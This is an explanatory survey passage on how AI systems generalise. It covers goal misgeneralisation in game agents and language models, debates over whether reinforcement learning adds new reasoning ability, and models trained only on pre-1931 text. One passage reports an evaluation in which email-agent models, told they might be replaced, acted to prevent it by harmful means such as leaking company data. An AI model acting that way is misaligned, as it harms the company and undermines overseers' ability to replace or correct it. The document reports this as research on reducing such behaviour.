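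The win rates do not measure how much the program failed to learn. An adversary searches for rings the program misjudges and plays them repeatedly, so a program that judged 99% of ring positions correctly could lose most of its games to an adversary that had found the other 1%. To measure generalisation, researchers could train a program on rings of some sizes and shapes, then test it on a random sample of others.

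## Skill that transfers while the goal does not

When KataGo loses to a ring attack, it misjudges the position but is still playing to win. An agent can also fail by acting skilfully in an unfamiliar situation towards a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts effectively at all.

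Goal misgeneralisation also differs from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of misspecification in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

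### The coin in a new place

In CoinRun, the platform game described earlier, the agent's only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. For comparison, the researchers' conference slides give an example of a capability failure in the same game, in which changing the image contrast corrupts what the agent sees.

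The training data had no level in which fetching the coin and running to the end required different actions, and another 100,000 ordinary levels would not have added one. A measure of closeness based on the whole screen would still rate the moved-coin levels as well covered, because they differ from ordinary levels by only a few pixels.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares helped more. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000, which is too few to cover every possible arrangement of coin and obstacles. The agents must therefore have generalised from these levels to coins in other places.

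### How many levels separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues found that 2% coverage was enough to separate two goals in one game, but they tested no share between 0 and 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share more finely in three simple maze games. The table shows roughly how many training levels had to separate the goals before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

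| Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

A share of 1% can therefore be enough in one game and far too little in another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why small shares may fail. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal then falls short of the best possible average return by at most $\alpha$. If training stops once an agent is within $\varepsilon$ of that best return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may produce this agent.

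The theorem shows only that this can happen, not which agent training will find. It also explains why a few contrary examples may have little effect. In a similar maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner. Their agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

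Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that favour informative levels. These methods estimate the agent's regret in each level $\theta$, which is how far its expected return $V(\pi;\theta)$ falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so training repeats those levels more often. In the corner game, every version tested succeeded when 1% of the generated levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But these methods cannot repeat a level that never occurs, so when no generated level separated the goals, they could succeed only if the program that edits levels could create one. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return badly.

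### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, running to the end was a perfect substitute for fetching the coin during training. The keys-and-chests game shows that the match need not be perfect. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests, the most it can open is

$$\min(K, C)$$

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, each key opens one more chest, so collecting every key makes sense. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half of the keys are useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

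The extra trips are a mild failure, because the agent can still open the chests afterwards. The training setup discounted rewards by 0.1% per step, so a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the last chest by only about 10%. Chasing the pictures is worse, because the remaining chests stay closed. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it finds them more often than it opens chests, which makes keys easier to learn from.

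### When the reward fits both goals

Suppose the programmers of CoinRun had rewarded reaching the end wall instead of the coin, at the same spot. With the same random seed, training would have produced the same rewards, the same parameter updates and the same agent. In general, if two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ agree on everything that can happen in training, then every policy $\pi$ has the same expected return under both:

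$$V^{R}_{\text{train}}(\pi) = V^{R'}_{\text{train}}(\pi)$$

The training data therefore cannot determine which goal the agent will pursue when the two goals call for different behaviour, so inductive bias determines it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a looser condition, goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals have the same optimal policies in training. It proves that training under this condition may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

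Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. The training reward does not determine which choice is correct, so whether the agent failed depends on whether its designer wanted it to seek lines or yellow things.

Training can also magnify a slight initial preference between two equally rewarded goals. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a simplified agent that chooses among fixed policies with probabilities $w_i$. If $r_i$ is the average training reward of policy $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average over all of them, reinforcement learning changes the score $\eta_i$ that determines $w_i$ at the rate

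$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

The factor $w_i$ means that a policy the agent already uses more often gains faster. Suppose two policies always earn a reward of 1 and a third earns nothing, and the agent starts by using them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. By the time the third has fallen to 4%, the first two have reached 72% and 24%. The ratio between them has grown from 3 to 2 to 3 to 1, even though they always earn the same reward.

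Researchers would like to predict which goal an agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with more than 100 different sequences of training stages and tested each in over 250 out-of-distribution environments. It introduces a method that predicts an agent's behaviour from its training sequence and fits these data well.

### Evidence that an agent has a goal

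A sceptic may object that the CoinRun agent has no goal at all, and that "it wants to reach the end" is merely our description of some learned reflexes. Langosco and colleagues answer with a definition based on behaviour. They compare how probable the agent's path $\tau$ is under two mixtures:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

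The left-hand mixture covers agents that pursue various rewards $R$, and the right-hand one covers "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules that map observations to actions. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are on average more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

The researchers tried this on a small grid with hand-built paths. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position came from an agent, but only 7% for a path that wandered at random. These results depend on which goals and devices the researchers include. For example, their devices could detect only the square in front of them. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable as environments grow, so it cannot settle the question for CoinRun.

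In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term to any learning system, not just reinforcement-learning agents, and require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal. An agent that could reach a corner but could not recognise cheese anywhere else might meet Langosco and colleagues' definition but not this stricter one. In one of Shah, Varma and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still follows it.

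The most useful evidence comes from tests in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the wall in CoinRun passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. But the network's critic, a second output that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's actions well, but no single goal describes both the actions and the critic's values.

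Sometimes the evidence does not support attributing a goal to a model. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum discussion of the work by Shah and colleagues, one of the researchers recalls testing whether a language model that summarised news would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its overall behaviour seemed odd rather than like the competent pursuit of some other goal.

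Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it navigated mazes described in text. In mazes with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that it associates keys with progress in games. Even so, it reached the goal in 98.9% of the mazes without a door, which is evidence against the idea that it had adopted keys as its goal.

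The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some matches are due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. The rest suggest that the model was sometimes pursuing the intended goal with an inaccurate map of the maze. But the probes may detect information that the model does not use. Changing the model's activity in a single layer at the probed positions did not alter its moves.

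### Language models that know the answer

Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. The training was designed to separate knowledge from its use. Each question carried the label A or B. "Alice" answered correctly under A and refused to answer under B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model played each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name.

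| Label on the same questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 63% |
| B | 40% | 0% |

The model had learned to answer almost always as Alice. The questions were identical under both labels, so the score of zero does not show that the model was unable to do the task. Refusing is not obviously the pursuit of a goal, so another version of the experiment provides better evidence. Instead of refusing under the wrong label, the characters gave the letter after the correct one, which requires working out the correct answer first. Training under one label again reduced accuracy under the other.

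The researchers planted the link between character and label, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less artificial case, in which language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning called tools such as web search because of superficial cues in the prompt. In tests where the cue was present but the tool was unnecessary, the rate of such calls rose by up to 39%. This is better described as a shortcut than as a wrong goal, because an unnecessary search does not have to serve any further purpose.

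In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that earlier training can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

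The same method had a large effect in a more realistic test. A model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Training on documents that explained the intended principles, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14% respectively.

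The conversations contained no such office scenario, so the improvement generalised to a new setting. However, the documents discussed self-preservation directly, so training covered the principle at stake but not the situation. With enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B also came close to zero without the documents.

### Competent at what

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. Most of that score reflects how often the coin happens to lie on the way to the end, rather than success at finding coins. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5% of levels, and the trained agent was seen running straight past it. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

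The mix of test cases can hide the problem. Suppose a test has 950 levels with the coin at the end and 50 with it elsewhere. An agent that finishes every level but picks up half of the moved coins by accident scores 97.5%. To find out what the agent has learned, researchers have to score the 50 levels separately and compare the result with that of an agent that cannot see the coin, as Langosco and colleagues did.

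In the same runs, the CoinRun agent is competent out of distribution at crossing levels but close to incompetent at fetching coins from new places. A claim of competence therefore has to name the task, and the test has to include cases where success at that task requires visibly different behaviour from success at the likely alternatives.

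## Reinforcement learning on language models: new abilities or more reliable old ones

When Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded a language model for correct answers, it learned to answer almost always as Alice, a character it had already been playing half the time. Developers use the same kind of training to make models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes their existing ones more reliable.

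### Learning from an answer checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answer with the known solution, or runs its code on test cases, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the score of answer $i$, called its advantage, as

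$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38.

If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $N$ attempts is

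$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a closely related training method, this is also each question's weight in training. With 16 attempts, a question that the model solves once in 100 tries has a weight of 15%, but one that it solves once in 10,000 has a weight of only 0.16%.

### Successes in k attempts

The same formula gives pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model succeeds 1 time in 100 on some problem, the chance that it solves the problem at least once in 200 tries is

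$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt, and training raises this to 90% on 40 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 60. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 36% of the problems on average, compared with 5% for the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model solves practically all the problems, while the trained model solves 40.

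*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models, compared before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at $k = 128$. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

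Yue and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more efficiently, but only solutions that the base model could already produce. They contrast it with distillation, which is fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model. A distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$, which makes sense because distillation trains the model on solutions from outside it.

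### A few decisive words

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model, on average, gives a high probability to each next word in a text. For two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the researchers concluded that the base model was likely to write them too.

But an average over all words can hide a few unlikely choices. Suppose a 1,000-word solution depends on ten choices, and the base model gives the right option a 10% probability each time. These choices raise the perplexity by only about 2%, yet the base model would get all ten right only once in 10 billion attempts on average.

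Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much such choices matter. They had the small model Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. On 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the base model solved 10.0% on a single attempt, the hybrid 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%.

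Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so about a third of the gain came from abilities the base model already had. The rest is harder to interpret because four per cent of a typical hybrid answer is about 250 tokens, enough to contain substantial mathematical guidance.

### Lucky guesses

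A base model can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked whether base models were reaching correct answers by luck by reading their solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 very hard GSM8K questions, and for 24 of them at least one solution was soundly reasoned. For AIME, the figure was 5 out of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. The base models also caught up with the RL-trained models on programming, where code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

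Wen and colleagues checked more solutions by having another language model judge the reasoning, and counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. The judge may have been too strict with the base model, whose answers are often badly formatted, although the researchers confirmed the judge's reliability by hand. Lucky guesses probably help explain why base models catch up in mathematics, but they are a poor explanation for the same pattern in programming.

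### Problems that the original model never solved

Critics also suspect that the training runs were too short, or too limited to one field, for a model to discover anything new. Most of the published experiments use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer because training is expensive, so they may not show what much larger runs can achieve.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented both the puzzles and the programming language for solving them, so neither could have been in the model's earlier training data. The model initially solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward did not help.

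The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps, they returned to the pass-or-fail reward. For another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%. If they had stopped after 400 steps, they would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

The test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles, so this result shows that the model learned a new skill, but not that the skill transfers. In separate transfer tests, trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and some new combinations of skills, but did badly on problems that needed a different approach.

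In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled everything their model saw by training it from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, solutions that applied one rule at a time exceeded this limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems from these levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, although neither level was in its reinforcement-learning data.

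It did so by inventing shortcuts that combine rules into one step. Given the rules that ae becomes c and bc becomes a, for example, it learned to turn bae directly into a. Its earlier training data contained no such combined steps, and they became common only after thousands of training iterations. The model built this new strategy entirely from rules it already knew.

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. These results are consistent with that rule because the model's outputs change during training. A solution may have a probability of one in a billion at first, but one in a hundred after the model has been trained on easier problems or rewarded for partial solutions. The original model's pass@k therefore does not set a permanent limit on what the trained model can solve.

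### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model several functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of them. The model learned to apply combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than any in training. Training it to predict the next word on the same data did not have this effect. In a blog post, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They argue that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning only on tasks where the base models already do fairly well.

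Other experiments also suggest that models need practice at combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills helps less with combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that required both. Even practice on combined problems may not be enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if the model had first studied worked examples of two-part problems.

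### What a model can sample

The difference between these results may depend on how often the starting model produces a complete solution. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea as "coverage", the probability that a model gives to good responses. This might be called sampling coverage, to distinguish it from coverage of a task by training data, which concerns what the data contain.

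Let $\pi$ be a distribution that produces good responses $y$ to questions $x$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the model. The coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of good responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under $\pi$. Chen and colleagues prove that a low share is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about $N$ responses and keeps the best. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

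Average pretraining loss is a less reliable guide. Suppose each of 100 questions has one good response. Model A gives that response a probability of 5% on every question. Model B gives it 100% on 90 questions and one in a million on the other ten.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the good responses | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| pass@1 | 5% | 90% |
| pass@100 | 99.4% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss, but reinforcement learning could hardly improve it on the last ten questions because the model almost never produces a correct answer to reward. Model A produces correct answers to all ten. The average loss combines the many easy cases with the few nearly impossible ones, which the coverage profile counts separately.

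Chen and colleagues observed this difference when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. A measure equivalent to the average loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N better for large $N$. They also prove that ordinary next-word training can achieve good coverage even when the loss on whole responses stays high, as it often does for long responses.

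Their theory assumes that the pretraining data include good responses to the task, so sampling coverage normally depends on data coverage. But in the rewriting experiment, the model came to produce shortcuts that were absent from the training data. A model may also almost never produce a solution that its data contained. A high pass@k therefore does not show whether the training data contained similar problems, and a rise in pass@k is not by itself evidence of out-of-distribution competence.

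### When complete solutions never occur

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills if it knows each one but never produces a complete solution. The skills were two operations on a five-digit string. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations in a row, including both kinds. Qu gave copies of Qwen3-1.7B different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning.

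| Supervised training | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, and 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Both, and 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The second model could perform each operation perfectly by itself, but reinforcement learning did not help because the model never got a full solution right. A hundred examples that combined the operations were enough to get learning started. Once the model was solving most problems, training mainly made it more reliable on the first attempt, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

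Gemma-3-1B, however, improved from 0% to 48% without any combined examples. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, but none of the test problems. Rare successes can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning to improve a model, and a test score of zero may not reveal them. This could explain why *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues reached different conclusions, but nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

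Qu proposes that researchers measure both how often a model produces full solutions and how well it performs each step. The case for measuring the steps is weaker so far. Some models learned to use the second operation within longer problems but still failed at it alone, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing steps separately improves predictions.

If a model never solves a problem, developers can supply some of the missing solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems near the model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. However, the teacher's guidance is new training data, so the improvement does not show what the model could have learned from reinforcement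 learning alone.

### Why pass@k rises on some tasks and falls on others

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in the same model. After reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024 on mathematics tests than before. On BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the change in pass@1024 on one programming benchmark.

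The researchers then compared the methods used by the base model and the trained model, sampling 16 answers from each to 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers. These methods may not be new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

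The loss of variety may come more from the training data than from reinforcement learning. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to find paths through a graph. At the first fork, nothing the model had written so far showed which branch led to the target, but every training example took the right one. As training continued, pass@1 rose, while pass@k for large $k$ first rose and then fell. The model had become confident in its choice of branch even when that choice was wrong. When the examples worked backwards from the target, there was no fork and pass@k stayed nearly perfect. The same difference appeared with reinforcement learning.

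In another experiment, half of the solutions to school mathematics problems were in words and half were in Python code. Pass@k at large $k$ fell sharply when each problem had only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each had both. Varying the first words of a trained model's answers restored some of the lost coverage without retraining, so the model had not forgotten the other solutions. Zhang and colleagues' hybrid provides further evidence of this, as it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model.

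### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on arithmetic and navigation tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with changed rules and unfamiliar images, while models trained by SFT appeared to have memorised the training rules. But reinforcement learning worked only after some SFT had taught the model a stable answer format.

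The difference might come from the examples each method trains on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) therefore tries to narrow the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens any successful strategy the model already uses, while fine-tuning strengthens only those in the demonstrations, which may suit the model badly. Demonstrations from a larger Qwen model worsened Gemma's performance on every kind of task outside mathematics but improved some of Qwen's scores. Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some tasks.

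In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some earlier researchers had stopped fine-tuning too early. They trained Qwen3-14B on long, checked solutions to mathematics problems, then tested it on programming, science and instruction following. On several of these tests, scores first fell and later rose above the starting level.

| Fine-tuning data | Programming | Science | Instructions |
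|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 solutions, once | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 solutions, eight times | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 solutions, eight times | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The second and third rows show that, for the same amount of computation, training repeatedly on a small set of solutions worked better than training once on a large set. If fine-tuning produced only memorisation, repetition should have made transfer worse. It did so only when the researchers trained for much longer at a high learning rate.

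Good data and a capable base model were also necessary. A dataset with poor solutions reduced the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models mostly learned to write longer answers. Training also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the model's science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model must have been making better use of knowledge from pretraining, perhaps because it had learned to check its work and go back after a mistake. Fine-tuning can therefore make old abilities more reliable too. The science questions were outside the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data may well have covered them.

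## Problems whose answers could not have been in the training data

Researchers can avoid doubts about what the pretraining data covered by choosing problems whose answers did not exist when the data were written. They can train a model only on old text, test an ordinary model on work published after its training ended, or give it a problem that nobody has solved. The training data then cannot contain the answer, though they may contain text that makes it easy to reach.

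### A language model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The programming language Python appeared in 1991, so the text should contain no Python code.

The researchers tested a series of such models on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises mentioned earlier. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The models solved some problems, and the number solved rose slowly with model size. But every correct solution was either a single line of code, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

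In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". The model had to write the decoding function, and did so correctly by copying the encoding line and changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Luck is a serious alternative explanation, because the line has only a few symbols worth changing and the model had 100 attempts. Books from before 1931 also discuss ciphers and explain that subtraction undoes addition, so only the notation was new to the model.

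For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation as for talkie. The modern model was far better at Python, as one would expect given how much code is on the web. On standard tests, the two scored about equally in language understanding and numeracy, but talkie scored lower on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

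The rest of the gap may come mostly from mistakes made by the software that transcribes scanned books, rather than from the date. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

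Unfamiliar wording can also affect a model's accuracy. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a training-data cutoff of 1913. They had a modern model rewrite HellaSwag questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40% with the new wording, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The accuracy of talkie did not change significantly.

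### Later facts in old text

Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents containing anachronisms, but some got through. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The conversational version could also have learned them from Claude models, which judged its answers and took part in some of its training conversations.

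Luo and colleagues measured the leakage by asking several historical models about 1,744 events. They counted an event as recalled if the model gave the correct year and some information that was not in the question. By this standard, the conversational version of talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the later ones. When the researchers did not require the correct year, it recalled 0.9% of the later events, or about nine.

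This offers limited reassurance, because a model that cannot recall two-thirds of the events from its own period would probably also fail to recall most facts that had leaked in once or twice. Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to journals that the library catalogue dated by the first year of the series. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass as a work from before 1913, and the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from one such volume.

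A stray mention of the United Nations would not help a model write Python, so the leaks do little to undermine the programming result. They matter much more for a test of scientific discovery, where one misdated physics journal could contain the answer.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

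### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends this kind of test, in which the model receives only the earlier observations and the requirement that a theory be consistent. It also suggests testing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where no historical text could reveal the answer.

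One attempt is *Machina Mirabilis*, a project by Michael Hla that produced GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. Its training continued on old physics texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on discovery tasks. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, so there is also a version trained without it. The training data for another model, *GPT-1905*, stops just before Einstein's first paper on relativity.

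Either outcome of such a test would be hard to interpret. By 1905, Hendrik Lorentz had already published much of the mathematics of special relativity, so a model trained only on text from before then would mainly have to reinterpret known equations. If a grader who knows modern physics also rewards promising answers during training, the rewards steer the model towards the theory.

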